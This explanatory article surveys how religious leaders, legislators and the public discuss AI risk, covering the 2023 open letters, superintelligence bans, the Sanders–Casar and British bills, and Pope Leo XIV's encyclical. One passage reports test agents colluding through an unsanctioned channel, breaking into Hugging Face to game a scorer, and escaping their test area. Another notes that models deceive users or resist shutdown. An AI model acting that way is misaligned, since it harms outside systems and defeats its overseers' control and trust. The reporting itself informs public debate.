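# What business leaders, religious authorities, governments and the public say about AI risk

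## How AI risk became a subject for people outside the field

AI risk refers to the serious harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI). Until about 2023, it was mainly a concern of computer scientists, some philosophers and a handful of charities. Since then, popes, pastors, ministers, legislators, retired heads of state and the leaders of companies that don't make AI have spoken about it publicly. They speak on grounds other than technical knowledge. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on the subject at the Vatican. "We do not possess technical answers," he told the audience, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

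People use "AI risk" to refer to harms that have little in common, so the phrase is hard to interpret without knowing which harm the speaker has in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable to which a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives invited AI executives and academics. One member worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness, and a third about the energy AI consumes. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

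Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It can be local and brief, or it can lead to an existential catastrophe. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and values their makers intend. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

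Speakers also differ in what they want done. Some want a slowdown, in which companies develop AI more slowly. Others want a pause, which stops development for a limited time, or a prohibition, which bans a type of system until its developers meet stated conditions. These terms are easy to confuse, but someone can favour a slowdown and still think a ban is foolish.

Two more terms come from the study of politics. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted public figure that people use to form their own opinion. For example, a Catholic who has never thought about AI follows an elite cue by adopting the pope's view of it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. When AI companies warn about their own products, critics suspect them of attempting regulatory capture.

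### Who counts as an outsider

The non-technical elite are people with public authority or large resources who neither build nor study AI systems, such as bishops, ministers and executives of other industries. Some people are hard to classify. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, signed an early letter that called for a pause. He is famous for engineering personal computers, but on AI he is closer to a well-informed layman than to a researcher. Elon Musk signed the same letter, but he counts as a builder of AI because he had launched an AI company, xAI, by July 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*).

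Some religious figures are harder to classify as inside or outside the AI field. Bishop Paul Tighe, second in command of the Vatican's department for culture and education, is a former teacher who became one of the main go-betweens for the Vatican and Silicon Valley, according to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*. He knows the subject well but is still an outsider. Fr. Brendan McGuire was a technology executive before he became a parish priest, Mares (2026) reports, and he now advises the AI company Anthropic. He also had a small part in building its model, Claude, because he contributed to the document that sets out the model's values, according to The Atlantic's *Priests and theologians want to shape the future of AI*. Brian Green is a member of a Vatican research group on AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human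 Dignity in the Age of AI*. He teaches AI ethics at a university, so he counts as a specialist who advises a church.

When outsiders and experts agree about AI risk, it matters whether the outsiders got their views from the experts. A bishop who repeats engineers' worry after ten years of conversation with them gives it moral authority and a new audience, but he does not add an independent estimate of the danger.

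### Three questions to put to a statement

Readers can compare statements by such different people by asking which harm the speakers name, how likely or how near they say it is, and what they ask for.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known statement in the field, a single sentence signed by several hundred people. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

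The signers warned of human extinction. They did not specify whether it would come through a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or machines that nobody can switch off, or in some other way, and a government would prepare for those two in quite different ways. They also did not say how likely extinction was or when it might happen. They compared it with nuclear war only as a priority, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sign the statement as sincerely as a person who thinks the odds are even. They asked for very little, since "mitigating" is compatible with almost any policy. They did not call for a slowdown, pause or prohibition, and they addressed no government or company by name.

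The organisers deliberately left detail out of the one-sentence statement. In a short preamble, they explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Common knowledge is more than private agreement, because each person also knows that the others know. A more detailed sentence would have lost signers. Because this one contained so little, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign it while their companies went on building the systems in question.

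The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed more than the statement itself, saying that the coalition was "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures show that many informed people take the risk seriously, which was news in May 2023, but they cannot establish its importance or its size. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also raised nearer-term harms that the statement omits, including misinformation and malicious use, and called for "guardrails" before the larger harms arrive.

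The statement also came mostly from insiders. The organisers sorted the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and 31 of the first fifty names are listed as scientists. Nine of the other 19 held posts at technology companies, including Altman. That leaves only a few outsiders: the congressman Ted Lieu, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane. The press release mentioned another, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, who appears further down the list.

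### From the letters of 2023 to the alarm of 2026

The extinction statement followed another big letter that spring, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, and its letter answers the three questions much more fully. The signers named several harms: machines that flood the public with propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs", nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". They gave no probabilities but described an "out-of-control race" already under way. They called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

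*FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests that people misread the letter's demand almost at once. Within days, the Future of Life Institute was explaining that it had not asked for a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale. No leading developer paused, though the letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The institute's newsletter most prominently featured Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, together with Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari was the exception, since Taylor describes the roughly 1,100 early signers as technologists and AI researchers.

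Some technologists rejected the warnings about extinction. In July 2023, Taylor reports, more than 1,370 people, including business founders and academics, signed a letter stating that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS, the British professional body for computing, circulated the letter and said the proposed pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. The signatories still wanted strong regulation and international collaboration. Outsiders who looked to the profession for guidance that summer would have found much more disagreement about extinction than about whether to have rules.

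People outside the field became involved slowly at first. In February 2024 The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter that listed "ungoverned AI" alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The letter received 2,672 signatures. The larger change came in autumn 2025, when religious leaders and political figures from the left and right signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety judged that it had the broadest support of any open letter on AI safety.

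By 2026 people outside the field were organising on their own. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, groups that would probably disagree on most other issues. The papal encyclical followed in May. By the end of July more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

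In July 2026, speakers also gained a real incident to cite. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own, could exploit flaws in software. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Its apparent purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so as to trick it. The investigators warn that they had too much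 material to read and relied heavily on AI tools that are often unreliable. Whether the episode counts as loss of control is arguable. The agents plainly acted against their makers' intentions, and Ahmed cites reports that OpenAI took a week to notice that an agent had left its test area. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening.

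Public discussion of AI risk was most intense in September 2026, after warnings from people inside the field. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a far more definite timeline than anyone gave in the letters of 2023. The post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Other researchers backed him. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Within days the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's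 future* (2026) reported. Later that month Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute to world leaders who had raised the race to superintelligence at the United Nations.

### How the subject reached them

Open letters reach a wide audience through the news, but few people change their minds over a headline. Books gave the argument at length, and the notes to the pause letter cite several written for general readers, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. It is unclear how many ministers or bishops have read them, but some authors have taken the subject into politics themselves. Harari, who signed the pause letter in 2023, endorsed the British lawmakers' campaign three years later.

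Legislators at first got much of their instruction on AI from the industry. In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a series of ten "AI Insight Forums", whose stated aim was to educate lawmakers, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the first, which was held behind closed doors. Senator Josh Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", as Confino (2023) reports in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. His complaint was essentially a fear of regulatory capture.

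Campaign groups then set out to brief legislators. The most systematic is ControlAI, which began in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who gave briefings for ControlAI, reports holding 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and the rest with their staff. At each she asked for support for a short campaign statement. Staffers and members who saw an early draft told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After forty or fifty, the work grew easier because members introduced her to colleagues and constituents began to write in. Many of those she met were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users or resist shutdown without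 an engineer having programmed them to do so.

The campaign statement opens by appealing to the authority of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This refers to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, whose organisers had hoped it would have this kind of influence. The scientists' signatures served as an elite cue for the legislators, whose own names could then serve as a cue for other legislators and voters.

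By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment. The meetings may not fully explain this seemingly high yield, since members who accept a meeting about superintelligence are presumably the ones most open to the argument, and García Martínez herself credits part of the change to outside events such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes. The group has since taken the method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026.

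The Catholic Church learned about AI risk earlier than most parliaments did, through private meetings. In 2016 a group of Silicon Valley executives met Vatican officials in the library of a religious order in Rome, next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. Accounts differ on who approached whom. The Irish Times reported that the executives, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to reach the Vatican, while Hoffman recalled in The Atlantic that Salobir turned up on his doorstep in California. The meeting became an annual event called the Minerva Dialogues. Christian Today's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* notes that it has no website and follows the Chatham House rule, so those present may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Attendees have included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft,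 who later signed the extinction statement.

Smaller conversations took place at the same time. In Crux Now's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), McGuire describes one-on-one talks with several companies over seven to nine years and visits to Rome by executives, "all behind the scenes". The Atlantic suggests that the executives wanted to look serious about ethics, and that the Church wanted to be heard again after years of scandal and falling attendance. These motives don't make the exchange insincere, but they are a reason to keep in mind who was doing the teaching.

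The Church added concerns of its own to those of its guests. Tighe remembers a session in which the presenters showed how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to the patient. He thought that in an unequal health system these improvements would reach only some people and widen the gap with the rest. Hoffman recalls suggesting that AI, once its faults were fixed, might make a better criminal judge than a human, and a Catholic participant asking whether people have a right to be judged by humans. When Pope Francis received the group on 27 March 2023, five days after the date on the pause letter, he focused on the same two concerns and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. In the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), he warned that digital technologies appear to have increased inequality, and that algorithms which judge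 people by their past behaviour may deny them the chance to change.

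## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The most far-reaching demand from people outside the AI field is a ban on building superintelligence until its developers can show that it is safe. Supporters argue that leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence within about a decade, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. One can accept this argument without believing that catastrophe is likely. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, argued in PoliticsHome that no one will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. He said it would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else, so winning the race would not protect that country.

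Governments usually let a new technology onto the market and tighten the rules after accidents. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, thinks this would fail with superintelligence. He told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a regulator can't police the use of something more intelligent than the regulator (Hansard, 2026). The law would therefore have to cover development as well as use. If the first serious accident might leave no chance to tighten the rules, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer. Lord Strasburger, also a Liberal Democrat, told the House that people in aviation or the nuclear industry would find even a 1% risk unthinkable.

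People might still accept some risk for cures and economic growth, so the case also depends on whether a ban would sacrifice much of either. Supporters say it wouldn't, because controllable AI tools can deliver most of what people want. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Yuval Noah Harari calling superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Lord Patel, who opposes a moratorium, objected in the Lords that medicine needs AI to advance quickly, and gave protein folding as his example. But AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a narrow tool, as Lord Tarassenko had pointed out a few minutes earlier, so the example supports the other side. One success doesn't prove that narrow tools can do everything, though, and supporters of a ban have mostly asserted, without arguing for it, that such tools can deliver most of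 what people want.

Supporters of a prohibition want a law because they don't trust companies' promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing technology they could not operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But each company has reason to fear that its rivals will continue if it stops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. A national law would meet part of that condition by binding all the companies in one country.

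### One sentence with two conditions

Most of the famous supporters of this position signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, the date on Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), although Hardin's press release is now dated March 2026.

The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and set two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would cover development as well as release, so a company could not build such a system even if it kept it in the laboratory. Because scientists must agree that the work "will be done" safely, the consensus has to come before development begins. This is stricter than the usual rule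 for new drugs, which a company may make and test on volunteers before a regulator approves them. Scientists would have to judge the safety of superintelligence from theory and from experiments on weaker systems. Yoshua Bengio, who signed, thinks they must learn to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

The requirement for public buy-in is about consent. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that no developer of these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Voters could keep the ban in place even after every scientist was satisfied that superintelligence was safe, if they did not want to lose their work to it.

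The sentence that the signers endorsed doesn't define superintelligence. In a note above it, the institute describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release uses "most". A machine that beat every human at three quarters of cognitive tasks would be banned under the press release's definition but probably not under the institute's. The signers also don't specify which scientists count, how many of them may dissent, how and in which country public buy-in would be measured, or who would enforce the ban.

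Reports from the first day differ on how many people had signed. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gives a figure of more than 800, and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* gives more than 2,000, perhaps because the reporters checked at different times. The total soon passed 50,000. The Future of Life Institute at one point counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. In January 2026, Baroness Foster told the House of Lords that more than 100,000 members of civil society had signed.

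### Why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could agree

The press release and the first news reports name signers from groups that seldom campaign together.

| Group | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell |
| Other scholars | the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
| Business | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak |
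| Military and security | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; Jon Wolfsthal, formerly of the National Security Council |
| Faith | Paolo Benanti, papal adviser on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, former strategist to Donald Trump; Glenn Beck |
| Former heads of state | Mary Robinson of Ireland |
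| Royalty | Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Arts | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |

Only two of these names come from business, and neither is the serving chief executive of a large company.

Bannon and Rice could sign the same sentence partly because it does not specify a harm. The note above it lists several, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and extinction. Wolfsthal wants developers to know that the technology "cannot escape human control" before they release it. Gordon-Levitt is angry about products that "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Kim asks for "morally informed parameters". If the organisers had insisted on one of these reasons, they would have lost people who signed for the others.

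The ban also takes nothing away from the signers today, because nobody owns a superintelligence or has a job that depends on one. Many signers make a point of praising ordinary AI tools. The demand for public buy-in probably helped attract support too, because it appeals both to populists who distrust experts and to liberals who want democratic control of big companies. Left and right have both opposed the technology industry on other questions as well. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Bannon and Sanders, a socialist, have both fought the building of data centres.

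The conservatives who signed were breaking with their own side. A week before the launch, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treats his signature as a sign of strong concern on the religious right. One leader's signature is weak evidence for that, and the article discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. Still, a signature is harder to discount when it embarrasses the signer's allies.

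### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and argued that companies that admit to losing control of their products should not keep making them more powerful.

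The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill itself requires AI to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system only as good as a competent professional at most desk work would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. The ban also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

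The sponsors extend the ban to systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for a company's internal use.

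The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

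These terms are stricter than the Statement's in one way and looser in another. Sanders and Casar want the ban on superintelligence to be permanent, so no scientific consensus or public vote would lift it. The pause would end with an administrative step. An administration that wanted AI to move fast could staff the department quickly and write lenient rules, while one that wanted to stop AI could leave some posts empty.

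Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means the state dissolves the firm. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing models and the destruction of any superintelligence. American diplomats would seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

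The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In a survey reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters supported it. But even some natural allies withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

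By November Casar was proposing a smaller measure. In a podcast interview he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in early December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that three rival proposals from other members of Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Officials would judge models one at a time, so Congress would not have to outlaw a whole category in advance.

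### The British bill

British legislators had been pressing the same demand for longer. California Insider reported that by December 2025 the supporters of ControlAI's campaign included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the Lords debate in January by thanking ControlAI for its support and asking the government to seek an international moratorium. ControlAI then drafted a bill, which Sobel introduced in September 2026.

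ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill never compares the system with a human mind. It would impose three sets of restrictions. The largest suppliers of computing power would have to record who gets it, how much and, where known, for what purpose. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at cyberattacks, at manipulating people into serious harm, at acquiring money and at developing weapons and other dangerous technology. The bill would also ban deliberate work on AI that carries out AI research without human approval at each main stage.

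The penalties are heavier than in the American bill. A person who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model destroyed. A defendant charged with intentional development could not use good intentions or compliance with an industry code as a defence.

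Sobel's bill will probably not become law, because it is a private member's bill and Parliament gives these so little time that they rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, though it is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). This was a small shift from January, when the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the Lords that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it.

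### Can anyone define or verify a ban?

As soon as the Statement appeared, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it contained no plan for a moratorium and that one would be hard to carry out, the Center for AI Safety reported. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details. What happened next partly supports him. Within a year, legislators in two countries had written definitions, thresholds and penalties, but they had not agreed on what to ban.

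Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, thinks the critics misread its demand. He says it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Similarly, an airliner may not carry passengers until inspectors certify it, and people don't call that a moratorium on flying. Russell's description fits the Statement's first condition well but not its second, because public buy-in is not a safety measure. Nor can it be used to defend the Sanders–Casar bill, whose ban would remain however safe the technology became.

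Legislators also face a problem that Russell's comparison with airliners leaves out. Inspectors can test an airliner on the ground and with a volunteer crew, but officials could not know for certain whether a system can overpower the British state unless it tried. Both bills therefore rely on precursor abilities, and so they cover systems that exist now. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, notes that when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which may be true but doesn't answer this objection. The British drafters are a little more careful, because they would mainly punish improving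 a dangerous skill, not possessing a model that has it. Still, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did roughly what the draft describes as a cyberattack capability.

Supporters could accept all this. A ban meant to stop developers before they build a machine nobody can switch off needs a safety margin, and if today's models are already within that margin, that is a reason to hurry. But then supporters can't also promise that people will keep all the AI tools they have, which helped hold the coalition together.

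Lord Hunt offered a more encouraging precedent, which he credited to Baroness Harding. When Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. The committee set a somewhat arbitrary limit before anyone could cross it, and Britain's embryo research did well afterwards. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a limit of this kind. It will hold up less well than Warnock's, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, while the length of a day doesn't change. The capacity to deceive humans is even harder to measure.

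Lord Tarassenko, who opposed a moratorium in the House of Lords, concluded that it would be unenforceable after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Lord Markham, a Conservative who also opposed it, compared AI with nuclear weapons, which North Korea built even though they require enormous plants that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would leave its development to rogue states or even al-Qaeda.

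The peers who favoured a moratorium answered by citing earlier treaties. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of the world's nations have ratified, and Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Clement-Jones overstated how quickly countries joined the protocol when he said that all of them signed within two years, since universal ratification took until 2009. Both treaties are evidence that rivals can agree on a ban, but much weaker evidence that anyone could verify compliance with a ban on superintelligence. None of these peers explained how an inspector would tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

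ControlAI's draft comes closer to an answer by proposing registers of computing power. Markham probably underrated how visible frontier AI is. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so it is well beyond al-Qaeda's means and hard for a state to hide. Officials could use a register to see who has the chips but not what they are training, so they would also need access to the models. Thieves could also copy a finished model, because it is a set of files. A ban on very large training runs looks enforceable among countries that accept inspection. It would be much harder to stop people from improving models that already exist, or to deal with a country that refuses inspectors.

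A last objection is that an actor or a duke isn't qualified to judge questions of computer science. Some signers do overreach. Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but the definition covers only what the machine can do, and researchers are still trying to find out whether people could control it. This counts against Fry more than against the Statement, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed and which leaves the judgment on safety to scientists. The other signers claim a say in whether to run the risk, which doesn't require a degree. Some engineers inside the companies agree with the signers. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill because he thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

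Experts disagree about how close superintelligence is. Tarassenko reminded the Lords that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is a long way off and won't come from language models, while Hinton thinks it is much closer. If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would forbid nothing for many years. The rules on precursors would still restrict today's models, and those restrictions would be much harder to justify.

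## The Catholic case for slowing and "disarming" AI

Pope Leo XIV also defends slowing AI down, but his case doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence arrives, because most of the harms he names come from systems people already use. He set it out in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical he signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* puts its length at 42,000 words. AI is its starting point, but McLellan's *Pope Leo calls to 'disarm' AI in major document* lists war, modern slavery, wealth inequality and the erosion of democracy among its other subjects.

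### What authority an encyclical has

An encyclical ranks above a papal speech or a document from a Vatican office, and Catholic News Service describes this one as "authoritative teaching", though not every sentence in it is infallible. The Second Vatican Council asked Catholics for a "religious submission of mind and will" to a pope's ordinary teaching, so they should presume that he is right. But in 1990 the Vatican's doctrine office conceded that church documents may be deficient in their practical judgments about changing circumstances.

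Much of what Leo writes about AI is of this practical kind. He repeats doctrine when he teaches that every person has a dignity no one can take away, but he relies on facts and his judgment of them when he writes that engineers poorly understand their own systems or that a slower pace may be wise. A Catholic engineer who knows the facts better could disagree with him about pace and remain a good Catholic.

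Leo XIV signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended factory workers' right to a just wage and to form associations, while rejecting socialism. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of *Rerum Novarum*, since AI was bringing another industrial revolution. He repeated the comparison a year later in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), calling the change now under way "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences".

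### From the Rome Call to the encyclical

The Vatican had been working on AI for years by then, partly through the private Minerva Dialogues. Its first well-known public initiative was the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, launched it on 28 February 2020 and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also supported new regulation for technologies that threaten human rights, giving facial recognition as the example.

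The Rome Call was a voluntary pledge with no inspections or penalties, and a company could sign it without cancelling any products. It came out nearly three years before ChatGPT, and its signers were thinking more about software that sorts and judges people than about machines that act on their own.

Pope Francis then called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. That June, he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life and urged them to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

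*Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"), a January 2025 note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education, supplies the philosophy behind this case. It argues that the word "intelligence" misleads people when applied to AI. Computer scientists generally call a system intelligent if it performs tasks that require intelligence in humans, an approach that goes back to Alan Turing. According to the note, human intelligence is much more than performance, because it belongs to a living body, grows through relationships and seeks truth for its own sake. The note concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Leo's encyclical, which has more authority, builds on the note and adds arguments about the pace of AI development and who controls it.

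### Systems that nobody fully designed

Leo writes in paragraph 98 of the encyclical that AI systems are "cultivated" more than "built", and that people understand them poorly. This is a fair description of how companies make them. The developers of a language model choose its structure and collect a huge amount of text. A training program then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, over and over, until it predicts the text well. Engineers don't write the rules that the finished model follows, so they can't look them up when it does something strange.

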